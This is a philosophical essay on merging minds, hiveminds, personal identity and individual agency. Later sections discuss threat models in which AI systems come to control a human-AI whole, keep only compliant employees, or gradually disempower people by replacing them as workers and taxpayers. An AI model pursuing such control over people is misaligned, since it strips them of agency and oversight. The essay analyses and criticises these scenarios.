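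Schwitzgebel has pointed out an odd consequence of the rule against overlap. If people's interactions in a large election briefly gave the country a higher Φ than any voter's brain, every voter would stop being conscious while continuing to talk and vote as before. *Hierarchical consciousness* rejects the idea that only one of the overlapping systems can be conscious, and proposes that many parts of one brain have their own experiences at once. Its example is a driver who is lost in thought and suddenly notices that the journey is nearly over. On this model, the part of the brain that watched the road throughout had its own experience of doing so.

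Koch and other supporters of integrated information theory hold that, whatever program it runs, an ordinary computer has almost no Φ (the theory's measure of consciousness) because of how its circuits are wired. If they are right, the uploads that Torres imagines melding together would have no experiences to pool, before or after the merger. Philosophers who think that consciousness depends on what a program does would disagree, and on their view the uploads might merge if their programs came to work as a single system.

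## Whether a person would survive the merging of minds

If two people could merge into one mind, it would be unclear whether either had survived. The philosopher Susan Schneider opens her 2019 book *Artificial You* with an imagined shop that sells brain enhancements in 2045. One product, "Hive Mind", lets customers experience the private thoughts of people they love, according to the Library of Congress (2025). Schneider asks at what point a customer who bought such enhancements would stop being herself.

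"No longer herself" can mean that a person's character has changed or that she no longer exists. A soldier who comes home "a different person" has changed in character but is still the human being who left. Philosophers call this numerical identity: *x* and *y* are numerically identical if they are one thing, not two. Eric Olson points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* that asking whether someone is still the same sort of person assumes that she still exists. A merger of minds puts that assumption in doubt.

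### Two people become one

Suppose Ann and Ben merge completely into a single being, Cal, who wakes up remembering both lives. If Ann and Ben were both identical to Cal, they would be identical to each other. But they were two people, so at least one of them is not Cal. If they contributed equally, nothing seems to make Cal one of them rather than the other, which suggests that Cal is neither.

This argument assumes that one being has replaced two. If Ann carried on as a subject inside a larger mind, which Roelofs thinks possible, she would be part of Cal, and Ben could be another part without being identical with her.

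Philosophers disagree about what keeps a person in existence, so they also disagree about Ann and Ben. The answer can depend on how the two merge. The last column assumes that they uploaded their minds earlier:

| What survival requires | Implants join two living brains | Two uploads become one program |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without a rival | Neither is Cal | Neither is Cal |
| Psychological continuity, if people can overlap | Both survive | Both survive |
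| The same organism | Both survive | Neither was ever a program |
| The same pattern | Neither is Cal | Neither is Cal |
| A further fact | At most one is Cal, and nobody can tell which | At most one is Cal, and nobody can tell which |

Most philosophers writing on personal identity since the early twentieth century have favoured some form of psychological continuity. Olson illustrates it with a student who pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying the fine, and as an old woman she remembers her legal career but not the fine. The old woman has no direct memory of the student's life, but a chain of memories links them. Beliefs, intentions and character traits form such chains too.

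If Ann and Ben merge into Cal, Cal is psychologically continuous with both, so continuity alone would make Cal identical with both. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, avoided this by adding a condition. Two people at different times are the same person if they are psychologically continuous and nobody who lives at the same time as either is continuous with the other. Ben lives at the same time as Ann and is continuous with Cal, so the condition does not make Ann and Cal the same person. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, discuss a similar case, in which Albert and Bob become "Albob". They note that some versions of the theory would make Albob an entirely new person, while others would make Albob both Albert and Bob.

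David Lewis's account allows both Ann and Ben to survive. He thought that people could share parts of their lives, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac, so "Cal" names two people who now have all their thoughts in common. The account is logically consistent, but it would hardly reassure anyone who feared losing a separate identity, since Ann and Ben could never disagree again.

Olson has long defended animalism, the view that people are organisms. He argues that a human animal with a working brain appears to think, so if you are not that animal, there are two thinkers in your chair. Implants that joined Ann's brain to Ben's would leave two living bodies, so presumably two organisms, and both people would survive. But since an organism can survive in a permanent vegetative state, Ann could survive the merger on this view even if nothing remained of her character or memories, and most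 people who worry about merging want more than that. The main objection to animalism is that if surgeons moved Ann's brain to another body, most people would expect her to go with it, whereas animalists think she would stay behind without a brain.

Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern persists although the water keeps changing. *Artificial You*, a review of Schneider's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that a person's pattern consists of the connections between brain cells that underlie their memories, personality and emotional dispositions. Cal's pattern would match neither Ann's nor Ben's. Kurzweil could reply that everyone's pattern changes over a lifetime. But if he allows enough change for Ann to become Cal, he has to allow it for Ben as well, and then he needs a rule like Parfit's against rivals.

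Others think that identity is a further fact, which no amount of information about bodies and minds would settle. Some of them believe in souls. According to *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, this view implies that if I split into two people, I might be one of them and not the other, although I would be related to both in exactly the same way. Similarly, Cal might be Ann and not Ben. Cal could not find out by introspection, because Cal would remember being both. Parfit admitted that he could not disprove the belief that such questions always have an answer, but only make it look implausible.

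### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit's more radical claim was that Ann should not care very much whether Cal is strictly Ann. He argued for it by imagining that surgeons transplant each half of a patient's brain into a different body, and that both resulting people have the patient's character and seem to remember the patient's life. The patient cannot be identical with both, since they are two people. But people have survived with half a brain, so the patient would presumably have survived if only one half had reached a new body. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asked. He compared someone who regards division as death to someone who refuses a drug that doubles the length of life, the only difference being that after division the extra years run side by side.

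If the patient loses strict identity but nothing worth having, then identity was not what mattered. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and, above all, what he called connectedness, meaning direct links such as a memory of an experience or an intention that someone later carries out. Connectedness comes in degrees because direct links can be many or few, whereas a chain of links either reaches a later person or doesn't. As *What Matters in Survival* explains, Parfit argued in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* that identity may be indeterminate and that it is not what matters.

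Lewis thought he could accept Parfit's view of what matters and still agree with common sense that identity matters, because he counted the overlapping people as two from the start. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit replied that the two views are inconsistent. Other philosophers reject Parfit's conclusion and hold that a person has a special reason to care about her own future that doesn't apply to anyone else's.

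Division supports Parfit's view better than fusion does, because the people who result from division start out just like the original, whereas Cal, the person formed by merging Ann and Ben, would differ from both. In Parfit's example of fusion, one person loves the architect Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other loves the painter Giotto and plans to visit Padua. The merged person can have both tastes and make both trips. But if one hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the merged person will be indifferent to red hair and a floating voter. Opposing desires of equal strength cancel out, and if one is stronger, it remains in a weakened form.

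Parfit accepted that regarding fusion as death was less absurd than regarding division as death, but he still thought it a mistake. People welcome treatments that change their character, he wrote, and only "the very self-satisfied" would think of such a change as dying. He also compared fusion to marriage. People could choose a partner carefully, and perhaps try a "trial fusion" to check that their characters and desires were compatible.

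The comparison with treatment is weaker than it looks, because a patient who seeks help for a bad temper wants to lose it, while Ann would lose whichever convictions Ben opposed. If she has spent her life campaigning against the death penalty and he supports it just as strongly, Cal would have no view on it. Ann then has a good reason to refuse the merger even if she is certain she would survive it, because she wants someone to continue the campaign.

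Marriage is also a poor model for a merger of many people. A couple has only one pair to check for compatibility, but a thousand people form 499,500 pairs. If a million people with an average age of 40 merged, the resulting mind would remember 40 million years of human life, and if Ann was 40, her life would be a millionth of that. She could keep all her memories, but any unusual desire of hers would have almost no influence on what the merged mind wanted. By Parfit's own standard, Ann would keep much less of what matters in a merger of that size than if she merged with one carefully chosen partner.

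Parfit also imagined creatures that fuse in pairs every autumn and divide every spring. Each life lasts only half a year, so the word "I" refers to a short span. Each creature is psychologically continuous with two from the summer before, four from the summer before that, and so on. If fusing partners never shared an ancestor, a creature would be continuous with more than eight billion creatures from 33 years earlier, about as many as there are people on Earth, but it might have no direct psychological links to any of them. Someone told that a future hive mind will be psychologically continuous with her should therefore ask how many direct links will remain.

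### Schneider's warning

Schneider draws a much more cautious conclusion from the same theories. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book, she argues that anyone who wants to merge with AI must first know which properties a person cannot lose without ceasing to exist. Philosophers have not agreed on these properties, so people who enhance themselves radically may, "unbeknownst to them, end their life in the process". She also warns that if microchips can't be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would leave something that behaves like the person but experiences nothing.

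Schneider mainly argues against the view that a person is a pattern. She borrows a case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who could die at any moment from a brain condition, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan, he finds himself still lying in the machine and still ill. The android has the same pattern, but there are now two of them, so having Jake's pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow an unbroken path through space and time. Only the man in the scanner meets this requirement, so under it uploading no longer preserves anyone. Nautilus quotes her elsewhere as calling uploading "suicide".

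This is a strong argument against uploading as a way to live for ever. It applies less to joining living brains, which need not involve any copying. Ann and Ben would each follow an unbroken path to Cal, so the added requirement would not rule out either of them, and it would give no reason to say that Cal is one rather than the other.

*Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* rejects the requirement because it treats identity as something abstract, which has no location and does not move. The path that a body or a computer takes through space would therefore be irrelevant. That answers one part of Schneider's case, but Jake and the android are still two people, with different experiences from the moment the scan ends.

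Parfit would reply that Jake's relation to the android may contain much of what matters even if the android isn't Jake. Parfit (1987) discussed a similar case, in which his own life overlaps with that of a replica, and wrote that the replica fairly clearly would not be him and that he would be about to die. Anyone who thinks Jake has suffered a terrible loss, even though the android is doing well, has a reason to doubt that connectedness is all that matters.

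Schneider does not have to win these arguments, because her warning rests only on the premise that nobody knows which theory is true, which is correct. In practice, a successful merger would produce reassuring testimony whether or not Ann and Ben survived. Cal would remember agreeing to the procedure and waking up afterwards, and would probably report that Ann and Ben were both fine, even if Cal were an entirely new person with their memories. But Schneider's argument shows only that merging could end a person's life, not how likely that is. The risk is presumably much lower for a small enhancement than for a radical one.

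### A little at a time

Advocates of merging often expect it to happen gradually. Sotala and Valpola imagine an "exocortex", an artificial extension that works with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work together. They expect the brain to take months or even years to grow together with it. Two people who had done this could then connect their devices.

At first, Ann and Ben might share only memories. Parfit used the term "q-memory" for a state that is like a memory, except that the experience may have been someone else's. If Ann began to receive Ben's memories, she would stop assuming that every experience she recalled was her own. She might think, "Someone, probably I, did that", and then have to work out who it was. Their identity would be threatened once their thoughts and desires also began to merge.

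Suppose that happens slowly, and each month Ann loses 1 per cent of whatever still distinguishes her from Ben. Half of the difference is gone after nearly six years and 95 per cent after twenty-five, but no single month brings a noticeable change. In a similar range of cases, which Parfit called the Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace anything from none to all of a person's cells with exact duplicates. It is hard to believe that replacing one more cell could decide whether the person survives.

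Those who think identity is a further fact have to accept that there is a sharp line somewhere, even if nobody can find it. Parfit (1973) denied that there has to be one and compared people with nations. It may be unclear whether England was still the same nation after the Norman Conquest, but once historians know what happened to its people and its political system, they have nothing left to discover. If he is right, the question of when Ann ceased to exist may have no answer.

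Merging gradually does not avoid the problem of Ann, Ben and Cal. Unless people can overlap or live on as parts, at least one person no longer exists by the end, even though there is no single moment when that person is lost. Similarly, when two villages slowly grow into one town, there is one place where there used to be two.

Merging gradually does make the loss look more familiar. Most adults have few direct links to the child they were at five, and hardly anyone regards growing up as a death. If gradual change of that size is harmless in ordinary life, its size alone can't make it fatal in a merger. But a child's lost traits are replaced by ones that develop in the same life, while Ann's would be replaced by Ben's.

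Gradual replacement may also be a different process from gradual merging. In a newspaper article, Schneider discussed a Greg Egan story in which a "jewel" implanted in each newborn's head learns to imitate the brain perfectly by adulthood. *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be Suicide* reports her view that the jewel could never truly be the person. Her doubt seems reasonable, because the jewel is a copy that runs beside the brain, even if it takes years to learn. An exocortex that shares the brain's work from the start is harder to dismiss as a copy.

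### A mind that outgrows its origin

A person could change just as much without merging with anyone. Vinge argued that a mind must grow to live forever, because at a fixed capacity it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. He asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have, looking back, with the soul it used to be. He thought the later being would be everything the original was, but "vastly more".

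Only one person's life leads into this being, so the contradiction that arises for Ann and Ben does not arise. A theory of continuity would allow the original person to survive. It is less clear whether she keeps what matters. She might keep all her memories, but if her mind has grown a millionfold, they could be as marginal in it as they would be in a merger of a million people. Parfit suggested that beings with everlasting bodies should say of the distant past, "It was not I who did that, but an earlier self." For such a being, immortality would be more like having a long line of descendants than living one very long life.

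Sotala and Valpola also expect competition to weaken people's attachment to identity. An upload could copy itself whenever it could pay for the computing power. If the best upload in a profession were only a tenth of a per cent better than the next best and did not mind being copied, employers might fill the whole profession with its copies. Uploads willing to merge could gain a similar advantage, and eventually much of humanity might no longer care about preserving personal identity. This is a plausible account of how attitudes might change, but it would not show that the indifferent uploads were right. Selection would favour them because they multiplied, whether or not they lost anything by it.

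### Merging for an afternoon

Ann and Ben might prefer to connect their brains for an afternoon and then separate. Sotala and Valpola suggest that disconnecting the brains could recreate two minds similar to the original pair. They say a merged mind might want this if, for example, two minds merged because they both supported communism, then discovered that one wanted to promote Leninism and the other Maoism.

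Parfit imagined being able to disconnect the halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam, he divides his mind, works on a different calculation with each hand, then reunites it and remembers doing both. For a few minutes there are two streams of consciousness, but he thought it natural to say that only one person took the exam, because the mind was soon reunited and there was only one body. Ann and Ben are the reverse case. They have two bodies and soon separate, so it seems natural to say that two people spent the afternoon sharing one stream of thought.

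Animalists can say that Ann never went away, since her organism was there throughout. On Lewis's view, she and Ben were two people who overlapped for an afternoon, as two roads overlap where they share a bridge. Someone who thinks a person is a pattern can say that Ann returns when her pattern does, even if she did not exist in between. But a technician could also restore her pattern from a backup, and do so twice, which raises the problem of Jake and the android again.

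The strict rule against rivals makes it much harder to say that Ann returns. The woman who walks away is linked through Cal to both Ann and Ben, so she may count as a new person in Ann's body. A defender of Ann's return could answer that her brain kept many of her habits and beliefs throughout, and that these links never passed through Ben. If identity is a further fact beyond such links, Ann might return, might not, or might even wake up in Ben's body with his character, and no test could tell these cases apart.

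For Parfit, the useful question would be how much of Ann comes back, which depends on what the merger did to her. If her hatred of red hair and Ben's love of it cancelled out, and neither brain kept a record of the original feelings, both would come out indifferent to it. A short or partial connection would probably change little. After twenty years as one mind, the two people who separated might resemble each other far more than they resembled the original Ann and Ben.

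Sotala and Valpola also raise the possibility of copying a mind and letting only the copy merge, which looks like the safest arrangement for the original. However, if copying a brain's contents counts as psychological continuity, then under a strict rule against rivals, making the copy would end the original's existence without any physical harm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Few people would believe that, which is a good reason to doubt the rule. A more practical difficulty is that a copy of someone who is afraid of losing her identity would share that fear and might refuse to merge.

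## Whether individual agency would end

A person can lose agency and remain the same person. Someone in solitary confinement still has her own opinions and plans, but she can carry out almost none of them. Conversely, if Ann and Ben fuse into Cal, Cal can form goals and act on them even if neither Ann nor Ben exists any more. A person can also join a group without losing either identity or agency. A violinist can play the way the conductor wants for an evening and still have her own opinions and decide for herself what to do afterwards.

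Agency involves both judgement (forming your own goals and views) and control (acting on them). A prisoner has judgement but little control, while a man who buys and votes according to his social media feed's recommendations may have plenty of control but little judgement. A merger of minds would mainly threaten judgement, and an economy run by machines would mainly threaten control.

### Groups with views of their own

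A group agent is an organised group with its own stable goals and judgements, such as a court or a company. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed why the judgements of such a group cannot always match those of most of its members. Suppose a committee will approve a drug only if it works (*p*) and is affordable (*q*):

| | *p*: it works | *q*: it is affordable | *p* and *q*: approve |
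|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict one another. To be consistent, the committee has to overrule most of its members on something. If it accepts the majority verdicts that the drug works and that it is affordable, it approves a drug that two of the three members would reject. If it rejects the drug, it has to deny one of those claims, even though a majority accepts each one.

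In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit illustrates what he calls the discursive dilemma with three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two judges therefore want a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground for it. The prisoner gets a retrial if the court votes on the outcome, but not if it votes on each ground separately.

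A different voting rule would not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that any rule will sometimes give the group an incomplete or inconsistent set of judgements if it accepts every combination of consistent opinions, counts all members equally and treats every question alike.

The group can even disagree with all its members. Suppose the drug must also be safe, and each of the three members doubts a different one of the three conditions. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so the committee approves a drug that none of its members would approve.

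In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argued that group agents do not threaten the agency of their members. A group's views come only from its members' attitudes and the procedure that combines them, so it exerts no mysterious extra force on anyone. It also acts only through its members, who have to decide whether to play their part. For example, if a committee votes to approve a drug that one member thinks doesn't work, she can sign the approval on the committee's behalf, write a dissent or resign.

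This is convincing for a committee, but much less so for people who share thoughts and cannot leave. Suppose the committee's conclusion appears in Carol's mind as soon as the procedure produces it, and feels like her own idea. The group is then shaping the judgements that are supposed to determine its view. If she also cannot resign or refuse to sign, the group can act without her decision. The dilemma might disappear, since three people who shared all their beliefs would agree about *p* and *q*, but Carol would then have no separate judgement for the committee to overrule.

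### Union without loss of freedom

Some advocates of a collective mind have claimed that it would make people more individual. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected humanity to draw together into a single thinking layer around the Earth, which he called the noosphere. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he wrote that "union differentiates", meaning that the parts of any true whole become more distinct as they join. He thought love could unite people in this way, but that totalitarian states only forced them together.

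Teilhard was right that parts often become more different from one another when they join, but that doesn't make them free. Nerve cells and muscle cells can't choose what to become, even though they differ more than two amoebas do. Factory workers likewise don't gain freedom when each is given a different task.

In Principia Cybernetica's *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (1989), the physicist and former Soviet human rights campaigner Valentin Turchin and the systems theorist Cliff Joslyn addressed the problem of freedom more directly. They described evolution as a series of "metasystem transitions", in which separate systems integrate under a new level of control, as cells did when they formed organisms and people did when they formed societies. They predicted that some people would next connect their nervous systems directly and become immortal "human super-beings".

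They admitted that integration and freedom conflict. They thought further evolution required integration, but that suppressing creative freedom, as totalitarian states do, would also lead to a dead end. To resolve this, they compared humans to the cells in a body, which continue to metabolise and divide, and whose activities keep the organism alive. They argued that free creative action is the corresponding human function, so a super-being would have to preserve it as "an inviolable foundation".

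When Joslyn posted the manifesto to a mailing list, the computer scientist Joseph Goguen saw signs of a totalitarian ideology in its talk of control and hierarchy. According to Principia Cybernetica, Turchin and Joslyn answered that they meant these terms in an abstract, technical sense and that freedom was essential to their philosophy. There is little doubt that they were sincere, but the analogy between free will and cell division weakens their answer. A body strictly limits when its cells may divide, and a cell that ignores those limits can become cancerous. If the analogy holds, a super-being would have a strong interest in controlling free will.

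Turchin and Joslyn also insisted that integration "can only be free", and expected only a small part of humanity to choose it. The rest would live on as "human plankton", unable to compete with super-beings that controlled the universe. People who refused to join would therefore have no say in the future.

Francis Heylighen proposed a looser union. He sees people, computers and the links between them as a developing "global brain", with the internet as its nervous system. In the 1990s he and Johan Bollen designed a web in which links grew stronger each time people followed them, much as connections between brain cells strengthen with use. The network would then learn from its users without anyone directing it. Heylighen expects such a system to benefit from diversity and to leave people free, because it has no central controller.

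People in a global brain would keep their own bodies and private thoughts, so it would threaten individual agency much less than a super-being would. But the lack of a controller does not guarantee freedom. If people follow the strongest links, and following a link strengthens it, a link with a small early lead can grow stronger until most people follow it and few ever see the alternatives.

In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier criticized the belief that the network is becoming a superior being. He argued that people who hold this belief design software to suit the network, treat individual writers and musicians as suppliers of raw material, and lower their own standards to make the machine seem intelligent. His objection applies even if the singularity never comes, because people who merely expect a collective mind could do this damage now. It doesn't show,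 however, that a global brain is impossible.

### The case for a hivemind

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by the philosophers John Danaher and Steve Petersen, goes further than Heylighen and defends giving up individuality. It describes a collective like the Borg of *Star Trek* arriving on Earth but letting each person choose whether to merge. In a hivemind this strong, the members have "dissolved" and nobody could recover them as separate agents. Couples and companies already form weak hiveminds, in which the members remain separate agents. Danaher and Petersen see no sharp line between the two kinds. A group can move gradually from one to the other by sharing more beliefs and plans, more experiences, or both.

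They begin by arguing that people should be open to the idea. A European man of the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery, so present moral views, including individualism, may also be wrong. This is a reason to listen to the case for a hivemind, but the same could be said of almost any unfamiliar way of life. Danaher and Petersen treat it as a warm-up, and base their main case on four goods:

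| Good | The case for a hivemind | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | Two separate minds always have a barrier between them | If two people become one, neither has anyone to be close to |
| Solving problems | Research now needs large teams in which nobody understands the whole | Such teams already work with separate members |
| Impartiality | Belief in a separate self encourages people to favour themselves | A hivemind could favour itself over outsiders |
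| Meaning | People find meaning in joining something larger that outlives them | A cause or a family can offer this without a merger |

They answer some of these difficulties. On intimacy, they reply that a weaker hivemind could leave people some sense of individuality, and that lovers already try to remove whatever stands between them. On problem-solving, they argue that a cure for cancer matters far more than who finds it. Both replies are reasonable, but they support close connection between people more than the complete merger the paper sets out to defend.

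Danaher and Petersen also consider Christine Korsgaard's argument that individuality is a practical necessity. One body can do only one thing at a time, so its motives have to be reconciled in a single plan, and this makes each human body a unified agent. They reply that technology could remove this necessity, as Korsgaard accepts. They add that a hivemind could itself be a larger individual, with much of what people value about individuality. If so, agency would continue, but it would belong to the hivemind, which would not satisfy a member who wanted to keep making her own decisions.

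A second objection is that communist and nationalist regimes put the group first, and millions died. Danaher and Petersen answer that those regimes were not trying to create a group mind, and that coercion caused much of the suffering. They therefore insist on consent. One complaint is that joining a hivemind would be like slavery, to which nobody can validly consent. They reply that a slave is still an individual who has lost her freedom, whereas a person who dissolves into a hivemind no longer exists to be unfree. They think joining is closer to assisted dying, to which many people believe one can consent. They also advise trying moderate forms of union before doing anything irreversible.

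To compare a full merger with dying is to accept that it would end individual agency. Valid consent then matters a great deal, but it is harder to judge if the merger is gradual. In one example, someone might first use an implant to send a silent message to her husband across a party. Later, a grandmother could watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes, and eventually people could share emotions directly. Each step might appeal to the person taking it, but by the tenth, the earlier nine have changed her, and some of her enthusiasm may have come from the people she is linked to.

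### What cells lost when they formed bodies

Turchin and Joslyn's analogy belongs to a wider argument that evolution has repeatedly turned individuals into parts of larger ones. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that natural selection would act on them as one unit. Genes formed chromosomes in this way, two kinds of microbe joined to form the complex cell, cells formed bodies, and insects formed colonies.

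The parts lost their independence in these unions. Genes in a chromosome no longer copy themselves separately, and most cells in a body leave reproduction to the eggs and sperm. In the complex cell, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey (2026) points out in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that the partner that starts such a union does not necessarily end up in charge. People built AI, but they could end up like the mitochondrion, supporting a larger whole that AI controls.

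*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment that shows how selection on groups can override the interests of their members. Researchers set up 60 communities of bacteria, each in its own well, with equal numbers of red-glowing cells and green-glowing cells, which grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours, they chose 30 communities, used each to start two new ones, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an even mix, both colours survived, although green cells still had the advantage within each well.

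The bacteria had no tendency to cooperate. The wells and the rule for choosing between them made each community behave like an organism that could reproduce or die. Rainey calls such outside arrangements a scaffold, and he thinks society could provide one for people and AI. If everyone had to carry an AI device, and each child received a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices, selection could act on each person and their device as a unit.

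People and AI systems do not currently meet the conditions for becoming a single evolutionary individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that human-AI pairs would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. People vary and have children, but their children do not inherit a particular AI system along with their genes. Companies retrain and update today's large language models, which influence people without reproducing alongside them. Rainey considers a human version of the beehive, in which most members give up reproduction, very unlikely.

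Selection on people would also be slow. The bacteria needed 70 days for 35 rounds, while 35 human generations of 25 years take 875 years. Businesses could change much faster. In his 2026 paper, Rainey imagines a company storing its routines and decision rules in an AI system, which others copy to start similar companies with new staff. Competition would favour the AI systems that spread best, and these systems might keep only employees who followed their instructions. This seems the most plausible version of his argument, because it needs no change in human biology. But the employees would still have their own minds and could have lives outside work.

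Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that an evolutionary individual need not think as a single mind. He distinguishes five levels of connection between people and AI, from using a tool to sharing one lasting system of memories and ideas that both sides can revise. He finds that AI commonly helps people organise information, but considers the highest level "not established". Some biologists think human groups became higher-level organisms long ago. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal that tribes with distinct cultures had done so more than half a million years ago. If that is right, people have formed their own judgements inside such organisms ever since.

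In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Hochberg says that a loss of autonomy in such a transition would not necessarily be threatening, because past losses led to more complex and stable forms of life. But a stable whole can be bad for its parts, and a person, unlike a liver cell, can mind that very much. Hochberg and Rainey hope that people will keep their agency. They want people to study past transitions in order to steer this one, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

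### Losing control without merging

People could also lose control of their lives while their minds stay separate. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that ordinary competition could cause this, without a sudden leap in AI or a machine that wants power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, these institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

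A government that gets nine-tenths of its revenue from taxes on wages would lose most of that revenue if it ruined its workers. If AI companies later supplied 99 per cent of the revenue, the government could neglect everyone else and lose little revenue. People might still vote, but they could no longer strike effectively, the companies could pay for persuasive campaigns, and each loss of influence would make the next easier.

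*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the harshest version of this process. AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. Many AI systems contribute, so nobody can point to one machine or decision as the cause. In a gentler version, the state could pay everyone a generous income but no longer need to consult them. People would be comfortable and have private thoughts, but little control over what happened to them.

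An important assumption in these scenarios is that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in the two scenarios it critiques. The assumption could easily be wrong, because people who lose their jobs can still vote and organise, and local opposition has already stopped data-centre projects. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, however, such resistance becomes less effective the longer people wait.

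Gradual disempowerment needs less new technology than a hivemind. It requires AI that can do most work better or more cheaply than people, but not a way to translate memories between brains. It therefore seems the more likely route to a widespread loss of control, even if it leaves each person's identity untouched.

### Thinking alike

Even without a merger, judgement could weaken if people take their ideas from the same few AI models. In 2025, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reported on brainstorming experiments with ChatGPT. Asked to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, nine participants using ChatGPT independently came up with the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". People working without ChatGPT had much more varied ideas.

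AI suggestions can also make one culture's writing more like another's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha published an experiment in 2025 in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, some with AI suggestions and some without. The model tended to suggest pizza and Christmas, and the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans when they had its help.

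Switching between companies' models may not help much. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave many models the same open-ended requests and often got similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most described time as a river or a weaver.

These experiments give good evidence that AI can make people's writing and suggestions more alike, but weaker evidence that it makes their thinking more alike. A person who accepts "pizza" to finish a task quickly may still prefer biryani. Shi recommends that researchers measure whether repeated use of AI changes what people remember, how confident they are and how they interpret events. Such studies could show whether the effect lasts after the AI's suggestions stop.

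People can reach the same conclusion independently, so thinking alike isn't itself a loss of agency. But a group that thinks alike can lose the benefit of having many minds. Suppose eleven people answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time. If they all copy one model that is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is also right 70 per cent of the time.

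A sensible collective would therefore encourage its members to think for themselves, at least while they have something to add. But if the model is right 99 per cent of the time, the eleven people would do better to copy it. They would then need reasons other than accuracy to value their own judgement.

### Consent, exit, privacy and a veto

Whether people kept their agency in a closely connected society would depend largely on what each member could refuse. The most obvious requirement is consent. Rainey's scaffold is an imagined society that obliges people to carry AI devices and pass their contents on to their children. If people could refuse, or choose a different system for a child, selection would act much less strongly on the person and device as a unit. Consent means less under heavy pressure, though. If nobody can get a job without an implant, agreeing to one shows only that a person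 prefers it to unemployment.

Consent to the first connection is also not enough. The arrangement can change afterwards, so members need a way to leave. Danaher and Petersen say that people should be free to withdraw as long as they keep enough individuality to do so. That freedom would have to be usable in practice, and someone who has relied on a shared memory for ten years may be unable to do her job without it. The institute warns of a similar dependence on AI in its 2025 account of Rainey and Hochberg's work. Leaving is harder still in a disempowered society, because a person who can turn down an implant still can't easily leave the economy.

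Privacy of thought makes it possible to decide to leave a hivemind. People usually consider a doubt for some time before they act on it, and often discuss it first with someone they trust. If the hivemind could detect a doubt as it formed, it could reassure or distract the member, or change the memory that prompted the doubt, before she reached a decision. She might be formally free to leave but never come to want to. Secret ballots protect voters from pressure by hiding their choices, but members of a hivemind would need that protection earlier, while they were still making up their minds.

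A veto would protect each person's control, but only if it were limited to that person's own participation. If each member of a group of 1,000 could block any collective decision, and each independently objected to 1 per cent of proposals, only about one proposal in 23,000 would pass. A veto over the use of one's own body, memories and connection to the group would be far more workable, because the other 999 could go ahead without the person who refused.

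Even this limited veto would take time, so a hivemind competing with faster machines would have a reason to ask its members less often. If the hivemind also ran the software that recorded their answers, members could not independently check whether it had followed those answers.
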